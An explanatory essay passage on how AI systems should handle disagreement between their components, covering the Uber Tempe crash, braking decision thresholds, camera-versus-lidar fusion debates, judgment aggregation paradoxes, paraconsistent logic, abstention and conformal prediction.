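Contrast-consistent search, the method Burns and colleagues used to find truth in a language model's activations without labels, relies on consistency more directly. It takes a question and produces two versions, one that ends in "yes" and one that ends in "no". A probe gives each version a probability of being true, p₁ and p₂. Since exactly one version is true, the probabilities should add up to 1. The method trains the probe to minimise:

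(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + [min(p₁, p₂)]²

The term on the left penalises inconsistency. The term on the right discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything, which would be consistent but uninformative. Probe outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

A probe can reach a loss of zero without detecting truth. Suppose it gives 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version whenever the question mentions an animal, and does the reverse otherwise. Its two probabilities always add up to 1, and each is always 0 or 1. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved more generally, in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, that arbitrary features can satisfy the method's consistency condition. Even when a probe does detect truth, an inverted probe that gives a high probability to every false version has the same loss. Researchers need outside information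 to tell the two apart.

The method can still work despite the proof, as it did for Burns and colleagues. Truth may often be one of the most prominent features that meet the condition, but the method's success then depends on how the model represents truth, which the loss can't measure.

### Losing the alarm

Making components agree can also hide errors that engineers would otherwise have caught. In the earlier example, components A and B labelled the same 1,000 objects. A made 80 errors, B made 100, and they disagreed on 120 objects. Suppose engineers retrain B until it always gives the same label as A. B's errors fall from 100 to 80 and the contradictions disappear. But the alarm used to catch 50 of A's errors, and now it catches none, because B makes the same 80 errors as A.

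Conflicts between scores inside a network may not reveal errors either. C-HMCNN still has separate dog and animal scores beneath its last layer, and engineers could look for conflicts there. But in training, the network learns to rely partly on subclass scores to identify a broad class. In a test with artificial data, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz defined a broad class as the points in either of two rectangles, and its subclass as the points in one of them. When the rectangles didn't overlap, the subclass had a higher internal score than the broad class for every point in the subclass. These conflicts result from the network's reliance on subclass scores and aren't a sign of error.

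Consistency training doesn't always destroy the signal. Zamir and colleagues found that energy fell during training but still indicated errors afterwards. They attribute this to the paths learning to agree on familiar images but failing in different ways on difficult or unfamiliar ones. This requires the paths to use different cues, and B no longer uses different cues once it copies A.

Disagreements are easiest to preserve when the repair happens after prediction, because the original labels still exist. Software can record the contradiction and raise an alarm before it replaces any labels. After retraining, engineers can recover the old disagreements only if they kept the earlier component and still run it.

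## How should a system act while its components disagree?

When a self-driving car's components classify an object differently, the car still has to commit to one course within a fraction of a second, whether that is braking, steering or carrying on. Its software can do this without first settling on one label, because different labels often call for the same action, and even a small chance of hitting someone can justify braking.

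### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber was testing its automated driving system in a Volvo SUV with a human operator in the driver's seat. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (20 metres per second) when it approached a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The table follows the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

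| Seconds before impact | Label | Sensor | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Lidar | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Lidar | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Lidar | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Lidar | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Lidar | Stationary |
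| 2.5 | Bicycle | Lidar | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Lidar | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Lidar | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and earlier positions. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It therefore kept treating the woman as a new object with no known movement, although the sensors had been detecting her for several seconds.

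Only the label change at 5.2 seconds coincided with a switch from one sensor to another. All the later changes came from the lidar data, so this was mostly not a conflict between sensors. The system combined its three kinds of sensor with a priority scheme that favoured recent observations, so it held only one label at a time. The table lists only changes in that label, so we can't tell from it whether the radar or camera data pointed to a different one between changes. The record contains no proven contradiction by the definition used here, but the label was wrong throughout, because the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian.

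Keeping the earlier positions might not have saved her. At 3.9 seconds the label had stayed the same long enough for the software to use those positions, but it still predicted that the "vehicle" would drive along its lane. The design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. If the system had labelled her a pedestrian, it could have predicted her path only from her measured speed, and only while that label lasted.

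By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the crash required harder braking than Uber's limits allowed. The software then began a one-second pause called action suppression, which held back braking while the system checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber had added the pause to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The car gave no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact, when the software started a gradual slowdown. It hit the woman at about 39 mph. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

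Besides the pause, the impact speed also reflected the system's limits, which let the braking force build up only gradually. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking at 1.2 seconds within those limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber later allowed, the speed would have been 20 to 25 mph.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking system. One reason was radar interference between that system and Uber's. Another was that the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands from the two systems, and switching one off avoided such conflicts. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its system active. The system avoided the crash in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal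 sensors.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to treat crossing the road anywhere as a possible goal for a pedestrian. Uber also removed the pause and allowed emergency braking even when a crash was unavoidable. Volvo's system stayed on, with a priority rule for conflicting brake commands. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software and found that it would have recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The new version contained other changes, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the earlier positions.

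### Choosing an action without choosing a label

Braking makes sense when the expected cost of not braking is higher than the expected cost of braking for nothing. If p is the probability that the car will otherwise hit someone, it should brake when:

p × cost of hitting someone > (1 − p) × cost of braking needlessly

Suppose hitting someone is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly. If p is the probability that the car will hit someone unless it brakes, braking and continuing have equal expected harm when p is 1/1,001, so the car should brake whenever p is above about 0.001.

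In the running example, the camera channel gives the figure at the kerb a 0.9 probability of being a pedestrian, and the lidar channel gives it 0.2. If the figure is now standing in the car's path, the planner should brake on either estimate, because both are far above the 0.001 threshold. It can do so without resolving which channel's hard label is right, even though the labels contradict each other. The two estimates would lead to different actions only if a needless stop were more than a quarter as bad as hitting a person.

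Choosing a label too early can lead to the wrong action. Suppose the software gives an object in the next lane a 0.6 probability of being a vehicle and 0.4 of being a pedestrian. A vehicle there has a 0.05% chance of moving into the car's path in the next few seconds, and a pedestrian has a 50% chance. If the software picks "vehicle" because it is more probable, the risk appears to be 0.0005 and the car carries on. If it keeps both possibilities, the risk is:

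0.6 × 0.0005 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2003

That is 200 times the threshold for braking. Uber's software had a similar weakness. The car had good reason to avoid any object in its path, whether a vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown, so the label mattered mainly because the software used it to predict where the object would go.

A threshold of 0.001 is hard to use in practice, though, because it requires probabilities that are accurate near zero, where errors are rare and difficult to count. Among 10,000 objects with a stated probability of 0.001, engineers should expect about 10 pedestrians, but chance alone could easily make it 7 or 13. A car passes many objects, and if its software gives 0.002 to harmless signs and shadows, the car will brake for all of them.

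Needless braking is also dangerous, since a car behind may not stop in time. According to The Brake Report, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation in February 2022 after a rapid rise in complaints about Teslas, centred on driver-assistance features that misread the road and stopped without reason. If a needless emergency stop counts as 50 units of harm instead of 1, the braking threshold rises from 0.001 to about 0.048. Uber's worry about false alarms was therefore reasonable, but withholding all emergency braking for a second was a crude way to deal with it.

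### Either sensor or both?

Some systems receive only a yes or no from each sensor. For a car with two sensors, the simplest rules are to brake if either reports an obstacle, or to brake only if both do. Suppose each sensor misses 5% of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 1% of clear situations, and their errors are independent. With the "either" rule, the car misses an obstacle only when both sensors do, so it misses 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of obstacles. With the "both" rule, one sensor's miss is enough, so the car misses 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%. The "either" rule causes more false alarms, braking in 1.99% of clear situations compared with 0.01% under the "both" rule.

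The last two columns of the table show the total penalty over 100,000 situations, again with 1,000 units for each time the system hits an obstacle and 1 for each time it brakes needlessly.

| Rule | Misses (%) | False alarms (%) | Cost if 100 situations contain an obstacle | Cost if 1 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 5 | 1 | 6,000 | 1,050 |
| Either sensor | 0.25 | 1.99 | 2,240 | 1,990 |
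| Both sensors | 9.75 | 0.01 | 9,760 | 110 |

The "either" rule has the lowest loss where obstacles are fairly common, such as on a busy street. Where obstacles are very rare, the "both" rule has the lowest loss because almost every alarm from a single sensor is false. The two rules have equal losses when about one situation in 4,800 contains an obstacle.

Suppose one of two obstacle sensors raises an alarm and the other stays silent. The alarm is 95 times as likely with an obstacle as without one, and the silence is about 20 times as likely without an obstacle as with one. As in Bayesian fusion, the two results together multiply the odds of an obstacle by about 4.8. If the odds started at one in 1,000, they rise to 4.8 in 1,000, which is above the threshold for braking. If they started at one in 100,000, they stay far below it. A system that always brakes when either sensor raises an alarm,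 or only when both do, will therefore be wrong in one of these settings, so a good rule for disagreements has to change with the setting.

Shared errors reduce the benefit of the "either" rule. If both sensors miss the same 3% of obstacles, that rule misses 3% instead of 0.25%, while the "both" rule misses 7% instead of 9.75%. Cao and colleagues found more shared misses than independent errors would produce, even within 10 metres of the car, so 0.25% would be optimistic for a real camera and lidar with these error rates.

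Engineers can also apply an "either" rule to whole systems. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate safety system that checks every path the robotaxi company's driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. If the check finds a likely collision, it can block the path. After the Tempe crash, Uber gave Volvo's emergency braking a similar role beside its own software. An extra check like this catches more dangerous plans, but its false alarms can also interrupt safe ones.

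### Tesla and Waymo

In August 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that lidar and radar make cars less safe. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked in a post reproduced in Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025). He claimed that this ambiguity increases risk and that Tesla had turned off its radars to make its cars safer.

Tesla began removing radar from new cars in 2021. Musk said at the time that cameras are much more precise, so the company should improve them instead of working on sensor fusion (quoted in CleanTechnica, *Tesla Model Y Regains Top IIHS Top Safety Pick + Status*, 2021). He also told Electrek that vision had become so good that radar added more noise than useful signal.

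Suppose a car's camera raises false alarms in 1% of clear situations and its old radar does so in 10%. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it will brake needlessly in 10.9% of clear situations, assuming the false alarms are independent. Requiring both sensors to agree reduces false alarms, but the car then misses any obstacle that either sensor misses. To improve on both rules, engineers need to know how reliable each sensor is in the current conditions and how often the sensors fail together. If they misjudge these, adding a sensor can make the car's decisions worse.

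The argument applies only to sensors that are combined badly. Software with accurate probabilities could give a useless radar no weight, so adding the radar wouldn't make its decisions worse. Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur quoted by Electrek, says that fusion uses both sensors to produce a better estimate than either could alone, rather than choosing between them. Musk accepted part of this in 2021, when he wrote to Electrek's editor that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but he claimed that no such radar existed. Electrek replies that high-resolution radars were already available then and that Waymo now uses six per car. Its article is openly hostile to Musk, but it quotes his messages directly.

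Components can still disagree in a car without radar. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes Tesla's Cybercab as having eight cameras and no lidar or radar. Two cameras with overlapping views can support different labels for the same object, and so can two heads that share one camera's features. But a camera-only car can't compare its cameras with a sensor that fails for different reasons.

In the August 2026 post, Waymo describes its sensors as complementary as well as redundant. On this view, many apparent conflicts arise because one sensor provides information that another can't. For example, a camera image darkened by a dust storm isn't evidence that nobody is standing at the roadside.

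In a talk reported in Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, described a dust storm in Phoenix in which a car's lidar clearly picked out a pedestrian while its camera image showed almost nothing. He also explained that a separate network processes each sensor's data before the system merges them into one view. The answer to Musk's question about which sensor wins therefore depends on how much weight the merged network gives each sensor, rather than on a vote between finished labels. Outsiders can't check that weighting.

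Dolgov conceded that people drive with only their eyes, and that cameras may be enough for a car that matches human drivers or assists them. But he claimed that with cameras alone, safety improvements level off too early for a car that has to be much safer than a person. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), he also told the audience that more sensors improve performance but add complexity.

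Waymo says in its post that its driving data settle the matter, but it doesn't compare the crash rates of its cars with and without lidar or radar. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026), a Waymo executive says visibility was far better with all three sensors than with one or more removed. That supports the company's case for better perception, though it is Waymo's own account and he gave no figures. The article adds that stricter safety standards would favour Waymo because of its large head start, and that progress in AI could still open a faster route to driverless cars.

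Musk also claimed in 2025 that disagreement between sensors was why Waymo's cars "can't drive on highways", but they were already doing so. Electrek reports that Waymo had been running driverless freeway tests with employees in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles for years. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public that November. Those rides show that a car with three kinds of sensor can drive at high speed, but they don't show whether disagreement between the sensors adds risk.

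### Why crash data haven't settled the dispute

The best independent evidence on Waymo's safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Companies must report even minor incidents involving automated vehicles, but the data for human drivers cover only crashes reported to the police. The researchers therefore read the incident descriptions and kept only the incidents that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

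Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer such crashes per mile. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. The cities were San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

The rear-end figures are slightly relevant to Musk's argument. If conflicts between sensors often made Waymo's cars brake hard for no reason, other drivers should run into them more often than into ordinary cars, but they did so less often. The cars may have avoided these crashes by driving cautiously or leaving more room, which could hide a smaller effect from needless braking. The study compares Waymo's whole system, including its maps, separate safety check and choice of routes, with human drivers. It doesn't compare sets of sensors, so a camera-only version of the same cars could have done better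 or worse.

Tesla's robotaxis have driven too little for a close comparison with Waymo's. According to Electrek's report on Dolgov's talk, Tesla had recorded about 380,000 miles without a human supervisor, compared with Waymo's 220 million. Tesla has done well in driver-assistance tests. In 2021, IIHS rated the Model Y's camera-only front crash prevention "superior". In May 2026, a version of the Model Y became the first vehicle to pass four new US government tests, including one for automatic pedestrian braking, according to CollisionWeek's *Tesla Model Y First to Pass NHTSA’s New ADAS Pass/Fail Tests* (2026). These results support the claim that cameras can handle certain standard emergencies, but a driverless car must also handle bad visibility without human help.

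NHTSA is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that requires human supervision. The alleged defect is that the system fails to detect when poor visibility has degraded its performance and fails to warn the driver properly. The agency opened the investigation in October 2024 and moved it to a more advanced stage in March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) estimates that the investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles.

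Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* counts nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system either didn't detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla released an update after the fatal crash, but later analysis found that it would have affected only three of the nine.

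These crashes are evidence about the risks of relying on cameras in glare, fog and dust, but not about sensor disagreement, because the system had no radar or lidar output to compare with the camera output. Radar might have detected the vehicles that the system missed, but it might also have caused needless braking on other trips, which wouldn't appear in a list of crashes in poor visibility.

A fairer test would use the same cars, software and roads, include radar data on only some trips, and count both crashes and needless stops. Tesla may have relevant evidence. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that NHTSA demanded an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us" in July 2026. The document's title suggests that radar helped, but it doesn't show what Tesla measured or how well it combined the radar with the cameras.

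### Slowing down, looking again, handing over and stopping

Braking hard and carrying on aren't the only options. Suppose slowing gently costs 0.1 units if nobody is there, and reduces the expected cost of hitting someone from 1,000 to 200, because the car is slower and has more time to react. With a needless emergency stop still costing 1, the cheapest action depends on p as follows:

- below about 0.0001, carry on;
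- between about 0.0001 and 0.0045, slow down;
- above about 0.0045, brake hard.

Giving the car an intermediate action that does little harm when it isn't needed raises the probability threshold for hard braking from 0.001 to 0.0045. The car can then respond to weaker evidence than before while making fewer emergency stops. This helps when sensors disagree, because the probability is then often too high to ignore but too low to justify an emergency stop.

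Slowing down also makes it safer to wait for more data. At 20 metres per second, a car that waits one second before braking at 7 metres per second squared, Uber's limit, needs about 49 metres to stop. If it slows at 2 metres per second squared during that second, it needs about 42 metres. New data may resolve the conflict in the meantime, especially if the object gets closer or the viewing angle changes. But the same fog or parked van can affect every scan, so ten wrong labels in a row may be little better evidence than one.

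Handing control to a person requires even more time. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and react. It also reviewed research on automation and found that people are poor at monitoring systems that rarely fail, and that they become less attentive as the systems improve. Handing control to a driver is therefore a poor way to handle a sudden disagreement, but it is reasonable if the car can give plenty of warning, for example before it enters an area with known sensor problems.

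A car without a human driver needs a fallback of its own. It may stop at once, pull over first or continue at reduced speed, depending on what has failed and where. Stopping in a fast lane could itself cause a crash. Dolgov showed a Waymo car with a tree branch stuck over a sensor. Its wipers couldn't remove the branch, so the car used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. Overlapping sensors can help in this way even when they don't agree, but only if the software recognises that one of them is blocked.

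Safety rules mostly specify the result of a fallback. Arizona's executive order of March 2018 required companies testing cars with nobody inside to declare that the cars could reach a "minimal risk condition", a reasonably safe state such as a complete stop, after a failure that left the system unable to drive. The NTSB noted that Arizona had no process for verifying these declarations. NHTSA's 2017 guidance included the same idea among 12 safety elements, but it was voluntary and gave little detail about how to achieve them.

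UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping in countries that apply it, is more specific about handovers. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the system must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it begins a controlled stop, although it can act sooner after a severe failure. It must also deal with imminent collisions during that time. None of these rules specifies which sensor should prevail when sensors disagree, so manufacturers have to decide that and show that the resulting behaviour is safe.

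Fallbacks designed for failures may not respond to contradictions. Uber's system could hand back control after a sensor fault, but it reported no sensor or system failures on the night of the crash. Each sensor was working, and the software treated each new label as an ordinary update. To cover such cases, engineers have to make disagreement trigger the fallback, perhaps using checks like those Kang and colleagues wrote to catch rapidly changing labels in video.

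In Tempe, such a check could have reacted to the changes between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact. At 2.7 seconds, the car was about 52 metres from the point of impact, and a rough calculation suggests it could have stopped in about 42 metres even within Uber's original braking limits. The check would also slow the car for harmless roadside objects with unstable labels, so engineers would have to measure how often that happens in ordinary driving before using it.

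## Should the system report one verdict?

A car can brake without choosing a label, but it still has to output something for passengers, engineers, other software and, after a crash, investigators. When its components produce conflicting labels, designers can have it report one verdict, report the conflict, or abstain. They can also vary the output by reader, for example by showing the driver one label and storing both in a log.

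### The case for one verdict

A single label is easy to use. Planning software that expects one class per object can't process "pedestrian and not a pedestrian" unless someone programmed it to, and a driver with two seconds to react has no time to decide whether to trust the camera or the lidar. One label also makes responsibility clearer. If the system reports "not a pedestrian" and the car hits someone, investigators can identify the mistake and ask who chose the rule that produced it. A report that lists both labels always contains the right one, so nobody can show that it was wrong.

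The main objection to reporting one label is that readers can't see how strong the evidence was. In the earlier example, component A correctly labeled 97% of the 880 objects on which it agreed with B, but only 58% of the 120 on which they disagreed. If the system reports only A's labels, they all look equally reliable. Marking the disputed labels would let readers tell the two groups apart, and simple software could ignore the mark. Designers would still need a rule for choosing which label to report when the components disagree.

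### Why voting can't always give a consistent report

A majority vote can produce a report that contradicts itself. Suppose three modules each judge whether an object is in the car's lane, whether it is moving towards the car, and whether it is a hazard. An object is a hazard if and only if it is both in the lane and moving towards the car.

| | In the lane | Moving towards us | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
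| Module 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Module 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Module 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each module follows the rule, but the majority results break it. They describe an object that is in the lane and moving towards the car, yet isn't a hazard.

Legal scholars noticed the same problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of a defendant who is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Three judges can vote in the same pattern as the modules. In a more extreme example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Different majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the measure would work, and that the cost is bearable. But each employee rejects one of these points, so all three vote against the measure.

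List and Pettit proved that other voting rules have the same problem. Their theorem applies when at least two modules judge two independent properties and whether both are present. No rule for combining the modules' outputs can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible set of outputs, provided each module's own outputs are complete and consistent (universal domain).
- It treats all modules equally, so exchanging two modules' outputs doesn't change the result (anonymity).
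- It treats all statements equally, so two statements with support from the same modules get the same result (systematicity).
- Its results are complete, consistent and logically closed. It accepts every statement or its negation, never both, and accepts everything that follows from what it has accepted.

The table of modules shows why this is impossible for three modules. "In the lane", "moving towards us" and "not a hazard" each have the support of two modules, so a rule that treats modules and statements equally must accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, the report contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it must accept "hazard" while rejecting "in the lane", even though every hazard has to be in the lane. This holds however many votes the rule requires.

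Engineers can avoid the problem by giving up one of the conditions. They can have the modules vote only on the premises, "in the lane" and "moving towards us", and calculate the conclusion from the results. Or they can have the modules vote only on "hazard". In the example, the first method gives "hazard" and the second gives "not a hazard", so engineers need a reason to prefer one. The table shows how often each method would report a hazard if each module judged each premise correctly 80% of the time and all errors were independent.

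| What is true of the object | Vote on the premises (%) | Vote on the conclusion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| In the lane and moving towards the car | 80 | 70 |
| Only one of the two | 9 | 7 |
| Neither | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Voting on each premise finds more hazards but raises more false alarms, so it is the better choice when a missed hazard is much worse than a needless warning.

Reporting more than the final verdict also leaves a record of the reasons. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compared six language models on medical questions. On average, two models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but only 9% of the clinical concepts cited by either model were cited by both. Different concepts can both be true and support the same diagnosis, but a doctor who sees only the vote on the diagnosis can't check whether the models' reasons conflict.

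Weighting the modules gives up anonymity, and moderate weights don't prevent the inconsistency. If the modules have 40%, 30% and 30% of the vote, the results in the example stay the same. With three modules, weights prevent every such inconsistency only if one module has more than half the total and so decides everything alone. List and Pettit describe this solution, in which the group gives one member authority, perhaps only to settle inconsistencies. For a car, it may be more useful to rely on a different module for each premise, such as a camera module for the lane and a radar module for movement, and then calculate whether the object is a hazard.

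Majority voting is also safe if the modules differ only in how cautious they are. Suppose the most cautious of three modules outputs "yes" whenever either of the others does, and the least cautious outputs "yes" only when both others do. The majority then always matches the middle module, whose outputs are consistent. This is a special case of a condition in List and Pettit's paper, that the members can be lined up with the supporters of each statement on one side and its opponents on the other. Camera and lidar modules are unlikely to meet this condition, because each may do better on a different premise.

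A final option is to accept a statement only if it has very strong support. With three statements to decide, requiring support from more than two thirds of the modules guarantees that the accepted statements don't contradict each other. With three modules, all three must agree. They don't all agree on any statement in the example, so the system would report nothing.

### Storing a contradiction safely

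Designers who want to keep both verdicts need software that can store a contradiction without drawing absurd conclusions from it. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose a database contains both "pedestrian" and "not a pedestrian" for the figure at the kerb. It can infer "pedestrian or the brakes have failed" from "pedestrian", because an "or" statement is true if either part is. It can then infer that the brakes have failed, because "not a pedestrian" rules out the first part, and the same steps would prove that the brakes are working.

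In "How a Computer Should Think" (1977), the logician Nuel Belnap proposed a logic that prevents this. He imagined a computer that answers questions using several sources that are usually but not always right. It gives each statement one of four values (true, false, both or neither), depending on what the sources have reported. If the camera channel reports "pedestrian" and the lidar channel reports "not a pedestrian", the value is "both". If the lidar channel instead reports nothing, the value is "true", so the system doesn't treat a missing box as a denial.

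In Belnap's logic, "pedestrian or the brakes have failed" still counts as true, because "pedestrian" does. But "not a pedestrian" no longer rules out "pedestrian", so the system can't conclude that the brakes have failed. The contradiction affects only conclusions that depend on whether the figure is a pedestrian.

However, the blocked step is often useful. If a cyclist is in the left lane or the right lane, and isn't in the left lane, most people would conclude that the cyclist is in the right lane. Belnap's logic doesn't allow this inference in general, because "in the left lane" might have the value "both". The four values also leave out probabilities, so a conflict between 0.51 and 0.49 looks the same as one between 0.99 and 0.01.

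Engineers may prefer software that raises an alarm when it finds a contradiction. Shakarian and Simari (2023), in *Extensions to Generalized Annotated Logic and an Equivalent Neural Architecture*, show how detecting a contradiction depends on the values a statement can take. In an earlier version of the logic they use, a value above both "true" and "false" lets conflicting facts coexist, much like Belnap's "both". They remove that value and give each statement a range of numbers between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The full range from 0 to 1 means no information, and evidence narrows it. If one rule sets a statement to exactly 0 and another sets it to exactly 1, no range fits both, and the software can detect the inconsistency. The paper proves properties of this design but doesn't test a working system.

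The philosopher David Lewis took a different approach in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), separating inconsistent beliefs into fragments. Lewis had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained that different fragments of his beliefs guided him in different situations, and that no fragment contained all three. Because each fragment was consistent, he could use ordinary logic within it. A car could likewise keep one map based on camera data and another based on lidar data, and draw conclusions from each separately.

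But compartments also separate information that would be useful together. If one map shows that an object is in the lane and the other shows that it is moving towards the car, neither map alone implies a hazard, but Belnap's logic allows the system to combine the two facts.

Under either proposal, the car needs one rule for action, because it can't brake according to the lidar map and carry on according to the camera map. Lewis's account suits a person who relies on one fragment at a time, but the car's two maps describe the same road at the same moment. The report can still include more than one label. As the braking calculation in the previous section showed, a planner can choose one action from two conflicting probabilities. The system can store both probabilities along with the action it took. It needs the probabilities because "both" alone doesn't show whether the risk is high enough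 to justify braking.

### Abstaining

Abstention makes sense when a wrong verdict is worse than none. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule in "On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff" (1970). Suppose an error costs 1 unit, abstaining costs d, and a correct label costs nothing. If the most probable label has a probability of p, reporting it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The system should therefore abstain when:

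p < 1 − d

If abstaining is a fifth as bad as an error, d is 0.2 and the system should abstain whenever p is below 0.8. For the figure at the kerb, one weighted average of the camera and lidar probabilities was 0.62, so the system would abstain. With two labels, p is never below 0.5, so a system should never abstain if abstaining is more than half as bad as an error.

Chow's rule gives the lowest possible error rate for any given rate of abstention, but only if the probabilities are accurate. An overconfident classifier will rarely abstain, even when it is often wrong. The rule also assumes that all errors are equally bad, so engineers have to adapt it if missing a pedestrian is worse than a false alarm.

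Systems can also abstain when their components disagree. If the system in the earlier example withheld A's label for all 120 disputed objects, it would make 30 errors on the other 880, an error rate of 3.4% instead of 8%. But it would also withhold 70 correct labels. Avoiding 50 errors by abstaining 120 times is worthwhile only if an abstention does less than about 0.42 times as much harm as an error. An abstention may do far less harm than that when a doctor can review an X-ray the next morning, and far more when a car needs an answer immediately.

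The 30 remaining errors are cases in which A and B are both wrong, and adding more components may not reveal many of these. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied language models that judge other systems' outputs. The errors of ten such judges had an average correlation of 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

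10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

A unanimous verdict from the ten is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) describes a way to test unanimous answers from a panel of medical language models. The system searches for evidence against the shared answer and prompts the models to reconsider. If their answers change, that could be a reason to abstain.

### Prediction sets

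A system can also report a set of labels, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", instead of choosing one label or withholding them all. Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, produces sets that contain the right label at a chosen rate. If that rate is at least 90%, engineers can run a classifier on 99 labelled objects and record the probability it gives to each correct label. They rank these probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th, which might be 0.3. For each new object, the system reports every label with a probability of at least 0.3. If the classifier gives 0.4 to "pedestrian", 0.35 to "cyclist" and 0.25 to everything else, the system reports "pedestrian or cyclist".

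The guarantee doesn't require the classifier to be well calibrated. If the new object comes from the same conditions as the 99 labelled ones, the probability the classifier gives its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The set contains the correct label if that place is among the top 90. A poor classifier can also meet the guarantee, but its sets will be longer, and a set with both "pedestrian" and "not a pedestrian" always includes the correct label without helping to classify the object.

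The 90% is an average over all objects, which can hide serious failures. Out of 1,000 objects, the sets may omit the right label for 100. If 200 of the objects are pedestrians, all 100 errors could be on pedestrians, and the system would miss half of them without breaking the guarantee. Engineers can set a separate threshold for pedestrians, but they need enough labelled pedestrians. The guarantee fails if conditions change, for example if the labelled objects all came from clear days and the car is now in fog.

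A prediction set doesn't show why the system is uncertain. The system could output "pedestrian or cyclist" because the camera and lidar channels each assign similar probabilities to both labels, or because each assigns a high probability to a different label. An engineer looking for a faulty sensor would want to know which.

### What people do when they see a conflict

Reporting a conflict could help people find out which verdict is wrong, but in experiments so far it has mostly changed how much they trust the system's advice in general.

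In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from a model that classified 15 of the 20 reviews correctly. Some participants also saw a second opinion from another person. In an experiment with 428 participants, when second opinions usually agreed with the model, people followed wrong advice 12 percentage points less often but rejected correct advice 6 points more often. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, the net effect was a loss of about 1.6 points in overall accuracy, which was not statistically significant. If both changes stayed the same size, second opinions would improve accuracy only for a model that is right less than about 66% of the time.

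The results were similar in an experiment with 516 people, some of whom were told that the second opinions came from another AI model. These opinions were the same human judgments described differently, so the experiment tests the effect of the description, not the effect of real AI opinions.

Most participants probably didn't read the reviews closely. The 20 reviews had 280 to 300 words each, nearly 6,000 in total, but participants spent a median of just under three minutes on the first experiment. Lu and colleagues suggest that people used disagreement as a shortcut for judging the model's overall accuracy. People who read the material might use a second opinion better.

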